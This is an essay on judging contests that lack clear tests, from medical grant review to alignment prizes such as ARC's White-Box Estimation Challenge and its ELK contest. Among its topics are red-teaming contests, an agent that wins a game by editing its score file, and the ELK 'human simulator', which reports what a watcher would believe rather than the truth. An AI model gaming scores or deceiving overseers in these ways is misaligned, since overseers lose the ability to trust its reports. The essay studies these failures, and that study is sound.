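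El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality. The higher of two very high scores then tends to belong to the worse submission. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that if score and quality have an overall correlation of 0.9, picking fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. A seeker who chooses one submission from a hundred is picking the top 1%, which by the same guide is safe only with a correlation of 0.99995.

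Selection can also do harm if the errors depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case where the worst submissions tend to have the largest errors. As the seeker selects harder, the quality of the pick falls towards the lowest possible value. Something like this could happen in a contest for written arguments if people with no real solution put the most work into sounding convincing.

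Only data can show whether real judges make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two AI models trained to rate text as people would, and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. They also note that a bounded score prevents the problem in their setting. A panel that marks out of ten has such a bound, but many submissions may then tie at the top, leaving the panel no way to choose among them.

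### Problems that do not divide

All these models treat a submission as a complete answer from one solver. Nickerson and Zenger (2004), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm*, consider how the choice of who should work on a problem depends on how closely its parts are linked. If the parts are nearly independent, different people can work on different parts, trying changes and keeping those that help. They don't need to know what the others know, and a market can coordinate them.

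In an entangled problem, the value of one choice depends on many others. People who change one thing at a time get stuck on a design that no single change improves, even though a very different design is much better. To find it, they need to pool what they know and work out together which combinations to try. Nickerson and Zenger argue that markets do this badly, because people who sell their knowledge have reasons to withhold it and to steer the work towards what they already know. For moderately entangled problems they recommend a manager with authority, and for the most entangled ones a slower process in which specialists reach consensus. *Closed or open innovation?* (Felin and Zenger, 2014) extends the comparison to contests, partnerships and communities of users.

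The Busy Beaver problem was very easy to divide among contributors, because each could settle one machine without knowing anything about the others. Combining the evidence from ten papers on scheming is hard to divide, because how much each paper adds depends on the others.

Still, some contests have produced collaboration. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for software that predicted people's film ratings 10% better than the company's own. *Using Open Innovation to Identify the Best Ideas*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how rivals merged their teams during the contest. Automatic scoring let the teams see whether combining their methods had worked. Teams combining arguments about an AI agent's hidden objectives would have no such score.

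### Assumptions behind the numbers

The figures for insiders and outsiders are invented and are not estimates of anything about alignment. With some other means and spreads, the insiders would win even with perfect judging. The formula also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, that submissions are independent, and that a bad submission takes no effort to discard. A hundred outsiders who had all read the same popular book on AI would supply far less variety than the formula assumes. Reading their submissions would also take time from people who could be doing research. A developer who acted on a wrong argument about a dangerous system could lose much more than the prize money.

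In a field without solution criteria, a seeker would struggle even to tell which row of the table applied, because scores alone show only the combined variation in quality and error. In a contest with a test, the seeker can check some submissions and measure the judges' errors. Without a test, it can have several judges score the same submissions and use their disagreements to estimate the private part of their errors. But the judges' agreement mixes true quality with shared error. In the example where judges share half of their error variance, a seeker who took agreement for quality would estimate the spread in the quality of outsiders' work at 3.5, when it was actually 2.

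## Experiments on judging work that has no test

In 2010 Harvard University ran a contest on InnoCentive's website that asked for research questions instead of solutions. The contest, "What do we not know to cure Type 1 diabetes?", asked entrants to propose a well-defined problem or hypothesis for researchers to pursue. Nobody could test the entries before awarding the prizes, so a panel had to judge each one by reading it. Anyone who invites outsiders to suggest directions for alignment research has the same difficulty.

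### The diabetes contest

Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School*, describe the contest they helped to design. Harvard's president emailed more than 40,000 staff and students, and the invitation eventually reached more than 250,000 people. Over six weeks, 779 people opened the problem's page and 163 submitted entries. The organisers removed duplicates and incomplete entries, which left 150. About 41% of submissions came from Harvard. Only 9% of entrants said they knew type 1 diabetes research intimately, and for about 42% both the field and the problem were new. But 46% had the disease or had a relative or friend with it. Entrants spent 27 hours on average.

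A medical librarian labelled every entry with the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. Guinan and colleagues then compared the entries with random samples of 150 published articles on type 1 diabetes. The entries shared an average of 208 headings with a sample, while two samples of articles shared 306. The entrants were therefore proposing work on different subjects from those in the literature, but the comparison did not measure whether their subjects were worth studying.

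The judges were 142 members of the medical school's faculty. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had co-written papers with people who had, and a third had done neither. They did not know who had written the entries. The 12 entries with the highest average scores won $2,500 each. The winners included a human resources professional and a geologist who both had diabetes, a retired dentist with a diabetic relative, a college senior, a biostatistician and an endocrinologist. Guinan and colleagues don't say how many of the losing entrants were outsiders, so readers can't calculate from their article whether outsiders or specialists won more often.

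According to a White House account, one of the winners, an undergraduate, presented her proposal to the dean of the medical school, a prominent diabetes researcher. Harvard specialists then grouped the winning questions into five themes, and a charitable trust put up $1 million for research on them. Thirty-one teams applied and seven received grants. Researchers without much background in type 1 diabetes led or co-led five of the seven, although a conventional panel made up mostly of specialists chose the recipients.

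The seven teams were still working when the article appeared, and it reports no confirmed findings from the winning ideas. Guinan and colleagues think the process produced proposals that an ordinary grant review might have lost. They may be right, but no ordinary review panel judged the same entries for comparison, and their evidence is about how much reviewers disagree.

### How far reviewers agree

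To imitate an ordinary review, the researchers simulated panels of three randomly chosen reviewers who could fund 10% of the entries. Such a panel had an 81% chance of funding the entry that the full set of judges ranked first, and a 56% chance of funding the one ranked fifth. The chance fell from 44% for the sixth-ranked entry to about 26% for the fifteenth, although the full set would have funded all of these. These figures measure how well a small panel predicts a large one, which could itself be wrong.

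Guinan and colleagues also split the judges into six groups by seniority and closeness to diabetes research, and report that only four entries appeared in the top 10% of any two groups. This presumably means that two groups typically had four of their 15 favourites in common, compared with the 1.5 they would share by chance. (If it meant four entries in total, the groups would have agreed less than random choices do, which would produce about 17.)

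Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, evidently analysed the same 2,130 scores, so the two papers describe one experiment. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges, some of whom were more generous than others, for 19%. If the judges' private errors are independent, the 26% implies that about half of the variation in a three-judge average reflects something that other judges would also see in the proposals. For a 14-judge average, roughly what each entry received, the share is about 83%, though some of that could be error that the judges share.

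Low agreement is normal in grant review. An earlier version of the same research, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), describes a 1981 study of proposals to the US National Science Foundation, in which scores for the same proposal varied more than scores for different proposals. In a later study of more than 2,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council, very few scores differed significantly from the funding cut-off, so chance largely decided which proposals got money.

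### Specialists as judges

The diabetes contest was also a randomised experiment. The organisers gave each judge 15 proposals at random, so specialists and non-specialists scored work of the same average quality. Judges rated each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each judge was to each proposal by comparing the subject headings of the judge's publications with those of the proposal. Scores rose steadily from the closest judges to the most distant. The most distant judges scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest (standard error 0.33) after allowing for differences between proposals and between judges, and 1.10 points higher in a simpler analysis.

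One possible reason is rivalry, since a specialist may not want a competitor to get money. Boudreau and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the closest judges showed no extra harshness, and partly because judges were no harsher on proposals that were both close and novel, which would threaten them most. They prefer the explanation that specialists notice more faults. Any medical researcher may see a proposal's potential benefits, but it may take someone who has tried something similar to see why it won't work.

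If so, the specialists' scores are more accurate as well as lower. The experiment can't establish this because nobody knew the proposals' true quality, but it offers some indirect evidence. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the scores of each one's closest judges, the average proposal moved about 32 places from its position in the wider panel's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Removing some of the noise from the specialists' scores made their ranking of the best proposals differ even more from the wider panel's, which suggests that they saw something real that the others missed.

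They contrast their result with the economist Danielle Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which knew who the applicants were. The committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited a member's work, the opposite of specialists being harsh. Their decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of the research's quality more closely. So familiarity seems to have brought both favouritism and better judgment.

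An outsider could lose most of a point for reasons unrelated to quality if specialists judge the outsider's proposal and more distant reviewers judge the others. If equally close specialists judge every proposal, the outsider loses nothing relative to other entrants. All the judges were successful medical researchers, averaging about 100 publications each, so the experiment provides no evidence on how lay judges would have scored the proposals.

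### Unusual proposals

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together in the published medical literature. The most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), other things being equal. Most of this penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

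The estimate for novelty is much less secure than the one for closeness. The organisers could assign judges at random but could not assign novelty, so the analysis had to adjust for the author's publication record, the topic, the proposal's length and other features. Without these adjustments, novelty and score were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The necessary background data existed only for people at Harvard, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, these cover roughly 49 proposals, and scoring one proposal 14 times provides little evidence about novelty in general.

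It also leaves open whether the judges were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average. But they point out that novel research should vary more in how well it turns out, while the judges' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for ordinary ones. They think this suggests that the judges could not see the chance of an unusually good result.

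The novelty estimate comes only from people at Harvard. If it also applies to outsiders, and if their proposals are more novel, as the comparison with published articles suggests, a panel would mark down some of their work for being unfamiliar. Hiding the author's name would not help, because the judges in this experiment never saw the names. Adding judges would not help either if they all share the tendency. Specialists and non-specialists showed no detectable difference in how they treated novelty, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

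Later studies of grant review have mostly found similar results. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than 100,000 grants up for renewal at the National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far the researcher had moved from their earlier work and how much the project stood out in its field. On every measure, reviewers renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for novice investigators and in newer areas of research. This finding is relevant to outsiders, who are often newcomers to a field, but it comes from records, not an experiment. As with the diabetes proposals, a penalty for risk is a mistake only if the risky projects deserved more money than they got.

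Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of scientists to choose between hypothetical options. They note that agencies usually fund the proposals with the highest average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings. However, a funder looking for proposals that divide reviewers would not have found the novel work from the diabetes judges' scores, because those judges disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others.

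Bento and colleagues (2025) registered a field experiment, *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, on the form reviewers use to score proposals. Reviewers for the National Institutes of Health rate a proposal on five dimensions and then give an overall score, with no rule for combining the ratings, so their views on how risky a project is get mixed up with their views on how much it could achieve. They plan to test whether measuring these views in different ways reveals an aversion to risk. The registration describes the design and predates any results.

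### Ideas for products

Grant reviewers in these studies marked novelty down, but in research on new products, judges usually score novelty as a merit in its own right, and outsiders tend to score well on it. Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, compared ideas for baby products from a company's professionals with ideas that users submitted to a contest. Executives rated the ideas without knowing their source. Users' ideas scored significantly higher on novelty and customer benefit and somewhat lower on feasibility, which was fairly high overall. According to a summary with the same title by Moulvi (2013), only six of the 22 most novel ideas came from professionals. These users were outsiders to product design, but they presumably knew a lot about caring for babies.

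In *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014) made every participant both an insider and an outsider, because people who enter contests may be more creative than people who don't. They interviewed carpenters, roofers and inline skaters by telephone, 71 of each. All three groups have safety gear that people avoid wearing because it is uncomfortable: breathing masks for carpenters, safety belts for roofers and kneepads for skaters. Each person had about five minutes per type of gear to suggest an improvement, for their own group's gear and for the other two groups'. This produced 639 ideas, which eight experts rated without knowing who had suggested them.

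Ideas for another group's gear scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on novelty than ideas for one's own, and 0.22 lower on usefulness. These differences are small: if scores follow a bell curve, an outsider's idea would look more novel than an insider's in about 55% of random pairs, and the insider's would look more useful in about 56%. Both gaps were larger between skaters and the two building trades than between carpenters and roofers. The novelty advantage was concentrated among the more original ideas, rising from 0.03 standard deviations at the 25th percentile of novelty to 0.41 at the 85th.

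This is better evidence than the InnoCentive survey that distance from a field changes the ideas people have, because the same people did both tasks. Whether outsiders do better here depends on what the judges are asked to choose. A panel choosing the most original idea would slightly favour outsiders, while one choosing the most useful idea would slightly favour insiders. The outsiders' originality also comes partly from how it was defined, since the experts rated how far an idea differed from products already on sale in that market, and outsiders were less familiar with those products.

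The experts in the safety-gear study agreed much more than the diabetes judges did. Agreement on each of their ratings was above 0.70, where 1 is perfect. But they had trained together, and after scoring the ideas separately they discussed why they differed and could change their scores. Discussion can correct an oversight or spread one confident person's mistake, and the agreement figure would look the same either way.

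The product research above measures success by a panel's ratings, but *User-generated versus designer-generated products* (2013) used sales. It compared products that the Japanese retailer Muji developed from users' ideas with those from its own designers. The users' products had three times the sales revenue in their first year and five times after three years, a difference of about 1.25 billion yen (roughly $16 million) per product on average. More of them were also still on sale.

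Sales are a test that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, but Muji chose which ideas to turn into products and then developed and marketed them, so the comparison covers only the users' ideas that the company accepted. Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, notes that a product may barely resemble the original idea by the time it reaches the market, and that some people credit marketing resources more than the idea.

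### Two ways for a panel to be wrong

A panel without a test can reject good work from outsiders or accept work that only looks good. The experiments on grant proposals come closest to measuring the first error. In them, judges gave lower scores to novel proposals, but nobody showed that those proposals were as good as the ones that scored higher, so the lower scores may not have been mistakes.

None of these experiments measured how often judges accept bad work. A researcher could have measured this by planting a persuasive proposal with a known fatal flaw among the diabetes entries and recording how each group of judges scored it. Specialists gave scores about one point lower than non-specialists, and could have done so for either of two reasons. If they saw more faults, the gap suggests that non-specialists would have been more easily fooled by the flawed proposal. If they were just too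 harsh, the gap is evidence that specialists reject good work.

Following up the results would help identify bad ideas that were chosen, but not good ideas that were rejected. A company eventually learns which of its new products fail, and the seven diabetes teams could discover that a winning hypothesis was false. But Harvard gave no grants for the 138 losing ideas, so if one of them was the best in the contest, the organisers would probably never find out. To estimate how much good work a panel misses, a funder would have to support some rejected proposals chosen at random and compare their results with the winners'.

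That would work for diabetes research, where a laboratory can eventually test a hypothesis, but perhaps not for an argument that a new AI agent has no hidden objective.

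## Alignment contests with a checkable criterion

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has twice cut out a checkable subproblem and offered money for it. (Its better-known contest, on eliciting latent knowledge, relied on expert judges, and ARC has nothing to do with the ARC Prize for solving visual puzzles.)

### Filling in a table

In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two mathematical questions. Both concern a square table that records how closely pairs of arrows point in the same direction. If every arrow has length 1, the entry for two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Mathematicians call a table positive semidefinite if some set of arrows could produce it.

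Suppose most of the entries are missing. The first question was whether a fast algorithm can tell if any set of arrows fits the entries that remain. Sometimes none does. For example, an entry of 0.9 for arrows A and B means they are about 26 degrees apart. If the entries for B and C and for C and D are also 0.9, then A and D can be at most about 78 degrees apart. An entry of −0.9 for A and D would put them about 154 degrees apart, so no set of arrows fits all four entries.

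In the second question, the solver has the full list of arrows, so they are known to exist. The task is to construct a complete table that matches the true one at certain chosen entries and that some set of arrows could produce. For both questions, a method counted as fast if its running time grew roughly in proportion to n × m, where n is the number of arrows and m is the number of known entries. This is about the time it takes to calculate the m entries from the list.

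A proof that no such algorithm exists, under an assumption already used in the literature, would also have won. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at a leading theory conference. It still had to read the entries itself, and it warned that it might apply a higher standard if it received more than five wrong ones.

No one solved either problem completely. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial prizes of $500. Elad Hazan solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a relevant paper, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos posted a useful analysis, and Shalev Ben-David showed that the problem could be reduced to calculating the gamma-2 norm. ARC did not give the winners' backgrounds. Hazan is a computer science professor at Princeton known for his work on optimisation, and Ben-David is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Waterloo.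 Both were outsiders to alignment who already knew the kind of mathematics the question involved.

Two problems, both unsolved, are too few to compare with InnoCentive's 29.5% solve rate. If each had a 29.5% chance of being solved, both would go unsolved about half the time.

Part of the difficulty was precision. ARC wanted an algorithm whose running time grew with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra correct digit would add a fixed amount of work. After the contest, ARC guessed that only polynomial growth was possible, where each extra digit multiplies the work. If the work is inversely proportional to the permitted error, going from three correct digits to six takes a thousand times as long, whereas with logarithmic growth it takes about twice as long. ARC thought that even the weaker result would be challenging. Rico Angell's *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to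 Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024) presented algorithms of this weaker kind in January, a few months after the contest closed. Angell restated the problems as semidefinite programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, and used recent methods for solving those quickly.

By then ARC expected to drop the requirement that had prompted the questions. It wanted an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that makes a reasonable guess at a quantity from an incomplete argument and revises the guess when given a better one. Some quantities, such as the squared length of an arrow, can never be negative. ARC had hoped for an estimator whose guesses would never be negative for any possible arrow, all at once, and in a simple case that comes very close to filling in the table. The contest results suggested this would be hard to do quickly. Eric Neyman also proved that no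 fast estimator can meet a more general version of the requirement along with ARC's other conditions, unless two classes of computational problems that researchers believe are different are in fact the same.

ARC therefore expected to settle for an estimator that only had to avoid a negative guess about a particular arrow after receiving a proof for that arrow. The completed table would no longer have to be one that real arrows could produce, which had been the point of both questions.

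The correctness of Angell's algorithms doesn't depend on ARC's plans, but their value to alignment does. A question with a clear answer can therefore stop being the one that matters. The contest still helped ARC, because evidence that the problems were hard contributed to its decision to change the requirement. That evidence was limited, since the prize was small and drew a few useful entries, though ARC did conclude that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution.

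### Predicting a network's average output

ARC's second contest is closer to the centre of its research. The organisation would like to know whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Like scheming, such behaviour may not show up in tests. ARC hopes to work out the answer from the system's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. In 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts contests, to make progress on a much simpler version of the task:

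1. The network receives a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
2. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if that is positive and zero if it is not.
3. The second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on to the last layer.
4. An entrant's program receives the weights, which are random but fixed for each network.
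5. The program has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over all possible inputs, using a limited number of arithmetic operations.

The organisers closely approximate the true averages by running each network on an enormous number of inputs. An entry's error is the average squared difference between its estimates and these figures. According to AIcrowd, the grader then multiplies the error by the share of the compute budget that the program used, or by a set minimum if that share is smaller. Lower scores are better, so using less compute improves a program's score until it reaches that minimum. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, its estimates for that network are replaced with zeros.

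The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on as many random inputs as the budget allows and averaging the results. In the first phase of the contest, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs. One entrant estimated it at about 0.0405 for a single run, so 65,000 runs should give about 0.0405/65,000, or 620 billionths. Plain sampling scored 647 billionths.

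The alternative is to calculate from the weights, which is easy for the first layer. Each neuron adds up bell-curve inputs, so its sum follows a bell curve too, with mean 0 and a spread s that the weights determine. Replacing negative sums with zero gives an average output of s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves and are correlated with one another. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the neurons' values from layer to layer, including their averages, spreads, correlations, and measures of how lopsided their distributions are. Whatever the summary leaves out causes errors that build up with depth.

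### Results on the public leaderboards

The contest had a warm-up round followed by two phases that together offered $150,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase was to close on 17 October, about a month later than first planned, and the organisers were still re-evaluating the first-phase entries when it opened. One entrant wrote that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The public leaderboards and entrants' write-ups show which methods worked, but not who won, because results on hidden networks also count.

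In the first phase, sampling worked best. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd, counted 311 entrants. Doubling every input to these networks doubles every output, so only an input's direction matters, and the problem is to average over directions. Several teams independently found the same set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions, which comes from a construction named after a family of error-correcting codes. skye_nygaard (2026), one of the first to use it, scored 155 billionths, about four times better than plain sampling.

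Another entrant then proved that, on an idealised version of the problem, no fixed set of the same size with positive weights could do more than about 0.023% better. Software checked the numerical part of this proof, as it had the Busy Beaver proof. The author noted that the result did not fully explain the entry's score on the real networks.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries that illustrate the gap between the score and ARC's aims. One combined the evenly spread directions with formulas and a lot of engineering, and scored 91 billionths. The other used a refined form of ARC's method and scored 1,650 billionths, which is worse than plain sampling. But it did improve on ARC's method, by borrowing a calculation from cosmology. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that in tests on 30 networks it reduced the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order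 version.

The organisers changed the networks for the second phase to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, because a wider and shallower network suits methods like ARC's. The ranking of methods reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that was in about tenth place out of 139 on 10 September. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit in half the budget, then replaced a computationally demanding fourth-order term with a single fitted number for each layer, which halved the error, and finally compressed the calculation to a quarter of the budget.

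| Phase and networks | Method | Public score (billionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 32 layers of 256 | Refined version of ARC's method | 1,650 |
| 1 | Plain sampling | 647 |
| 1 | Evenly spread directions | 155 |
| 1 | Evenly spread directions, formulas and engineering | 91 |
| 2: 16 layers of 1,024 | Plain sampling | about 1,200 |
| 2 | ARC's example program, second-order | 393 |
| 2 | 504aldo's program | 5.4 |

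The second-phase score is about 70 times better than that of the example program ARC gave entrants, though the example was a simple starting point and not ARC's best method. Other entrants could check and build on the published code. One tested the fitted-number rule in a different program and found that it failed in deep layers. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different objects, and corrected a mislabelled claim that came to light in the exchange. Another entrant changed one line of the code and reduced the score by a further 3.5%.

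This is good evidence that people outside ARC can improve its methods when they have an automatic test. It is much weaker evidence that people far from the field can do so, because most entrants appear only under usernames and the write-ups seldom mention their professions. 504aldo, for example, is a one-person independent team with no stated field. The ideas borrowed from coding theory and cosmology fit the theory that outsiders win with methods the field doesn't use, but the people who borrowed them may have been specialists in neural networks.

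The rules encouraged entrants to use language models, and nearly every write-up from the end of the first phase reported that AI agents had run most of the experiments. 504aldo directed the work, but Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote all the code. When a model can supply methods from many fields, it is harder to tell whether an idea came from the entrant's own training.

### Protecting the score, and looking beyond it

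The contest needed human supervision even though it used a numerical score. For most of the first phase, two entries led the public leaderboard with scores that no published method could explain, one of them about a thousand times better than the best documented entry's. AIcrowd removed both entries at the end of the phase without publishing a technical explanation. One entrant exploited an error in how the grader counted operations, then reported it and asked for their own top-ten score to be treated as invalid. In the second phase, AIcrowd prohibited any calculation that its counter could not track.

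The public networks were an unreliable sample. The first-phase grader ran every entry on 50 public networks, whose results entrants could see, and 50 private ones, whose results they could not. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry whose use of compute varied across the public networks but was identical on all the private ones, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance. An entrant also found that the public networks were unusually easy, and that a random draw would be that easy only about one time in 500. For the second phase, the organisers planned to rank the final entries on fresh networks, which protects the ranking against programs fitted to known cases.

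None of this would stop an entry from scoring well without cheating and still teaching ARC nothing. For example, multiplying one formula's answer by about 0.992 cuts its error to about a third of what it was. Two teams found this number by trial and error, and nobody has been able to derive it. Using it improves the score, but ARC wants methods it can later adapt to trained networks, and an unexplained constant that works for random networks may be useless there.

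ARC therefore set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the entry that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave the choice to ARC's discretion, but favour methods that calculate from the weights over those that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new ideas of this kind had improved performance most. Entrants have to say how much they used language models and label unchecked explanations as guesswork.

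This again requires a fuzzy judgment, but an easier one than in the diabetes contest. The judges already know from the score that the method works, so they only have to decide why it works and whether the reason is interesting. But a valuable idea may score poorly. Team Puffi's refinement of ARC's method scored 18 times worse than its other entry, and a judge who read from the top of the leaderboard might never get to it.

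The prizes for the best scores also encouraged people to keep their methods secret, at least until the end. One entrant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation. ARC's prize for understanding, and smaller ones for helping the community, gave people a reason to publish.

Using random networks was a compromise. When an entrant asked for trained ones, an organiser replied that people could then use a great deal of computing power beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answer, and that methods based on understanding would struggle to beat it. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will extend to trained ones, one training step at a time, but a winning score does not test whether they will.

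### Contests for failures

Some alignment contests ask entrants to make an AI system misbehave. A successful entry is far easier to check than a claim that a system is safe, because one reproducible example shows that a failure is possible. Unsuccessful attempts, however many, can't prove that a system has no hidden objective.

In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find previously unreported harmful behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had just made public. Nils Durner, who presented his findings afterwards, writes that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that the jurors came from leading AI companies. Fifteen teams of prize winners and runners-up presented their work. The jurors considered whether a failure could be reproduced, but also how serious and how new it was, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

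Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, ran a Misalignment Bounty in the same year. It asked for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and nine of the 295 submissions won awards. Judges can establish what an agent did from a log of its actions, and they can run the same set-up again. But whether the agent was misaligned depends on what its instructions reasonably meant. If someone tells an agent to win a game and it edits the file that holds the score, one judge may think it ignored the user's intentions, while another may think the instruction was badly worded.

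InnoCentive's 29.5% is the share of problems solved, and neither contest has a comparable figure because neither had a fixed list of problems. The nearest comparison is the share of submissions that won, which was about 3% for Palisade and about 4.5% for InnoCentive, where firms paid for 75 of roughly 1,660 submissions. Both shares depend on the judges' standards and the money available as well as on the quality of the entries. The headline counts from OpenAI and Palisade also do not separate out winners from fields far from AI.

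Finding a failure is probably easier for an outsider than proposing a fix, since anyone with access to the model can try something its developers did not think of. Finding failures still contributes to alignment, because developers need to know about a failure before they can fix it.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest with a cleaner test, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran it in 2022 and 2023. Larger models do better on most tasks, and an exception might expose a flaw in what models learn that would grow as developers built bigger ones. The organisers ran each submission on language models of many sizes from several developers and checked whether performance fell as size increased.

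Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none won first or second. One winning task asked models to complete a familiar saying with an unexpected word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and give the ending they had memorised. Some winners were graduate students in language processing, and so close to the field, while one entered under a pseudonym.

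Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then ran the eleven tasks on larger models, trained with up to five times as much computing power. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that performance kept falling with size on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on the last it improved with size.

The prize-winning results were correct for the models the organisers had tested. They mattered because of what they implied about larger models that nobody had yet tried, and for most of the tasks that implication was wrong. The entrants had met the stated criterion, but it covered only a limited range of model sizes.

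Findings about gpt-oss-20b have the same limit, since each concerns one model. But others can test whether a finding holds for other models if the entrant supplies the means to repeat it. Durner describes one report from that contest that included code for rerunning the analysis, and its finding also held for o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

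## Alignment contests judged by experts

Before those two contests, ARC ran one whose entries neither software nor a proof could check. In January and February 2022 it asked for ways to train an AI system to report its latent knowledge, which is information the system uses internally but that does not appear in its ordinary output. The training had to work even when the people asking could not tell whether the system's answer was true. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

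### The diamond and the camera

In ARC's example, an AI system protects a diamond in an imaginary vault by operating the sensors, locks and traps, while the owner watches through a camera. Many of the system's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner looks at the video that the system predicts for each plan and approves the plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. The video would end the same way if the plan let a robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

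To predict that video, the system must have represented the trick somewhere in its calculations. ARC wants to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the internal state of the part that predicts (the predictor) and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward correct answers on simple cases, where people know what happened, but this would reward two very different reporters equally. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into ordinary words. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. When a robber fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

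Adding such cases to the training doesn't help, because the camera would also fool the people who supply the answers. Where they make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator. The contest asked for a training method that would produce the direct translator instead.

### The counterexample test

No one could test a proposal by experiment, because the worry is about future systems that understand things people don't. ARC used counterexamples instead. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tries to describe a possible case, however unlikely, in which that method produces a reporter that gives plainly false answers to simple questions. A proposal survives until someone describes such a case. This lets a theorist try and discard many ideas quickly, in a field where people could otherwise spend years on insights that only seem important.

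ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) lists nine features that a breaker could assume. For instance, the predictor's model of the world may be vastly larger than a person's, so that translating it takes far more computation than imitating the person. After a robber tampers with the camera, there may be no way to detect it. ARC also assumed that the person already had as much help from AI assistants as the developer could provide, so proposing more assistants was not enough.

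An entrant won at least $5,000 for a method that handled every case ARC had already described, so the breaker would need to add something new. ARC offered $50,000 for a promising method it had not considered, or one that took a new idea to break. Entrants could also argue that some of the nine features were impossible or contradicted one another.

### One proposal and its counterexamples

The direct translator's answers depend on what really happened, while the human simulator's depend only on the video. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would think consistent with the video, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary with the internal state without being true. The best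 of these proposals earned only an honourable mention, because this counterexample was already on ARC's list.

The most popular proposal avoided that failure by rewarding answers only if they were useful to a second AI:

1. The reporter answers questions about the vault.
2. The second AI reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state.
3. The better the guess, the larger the reporter's reward.

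True answers should help, since the internal state reflects what really happened. Randomly chosen answers should be much harder to use.

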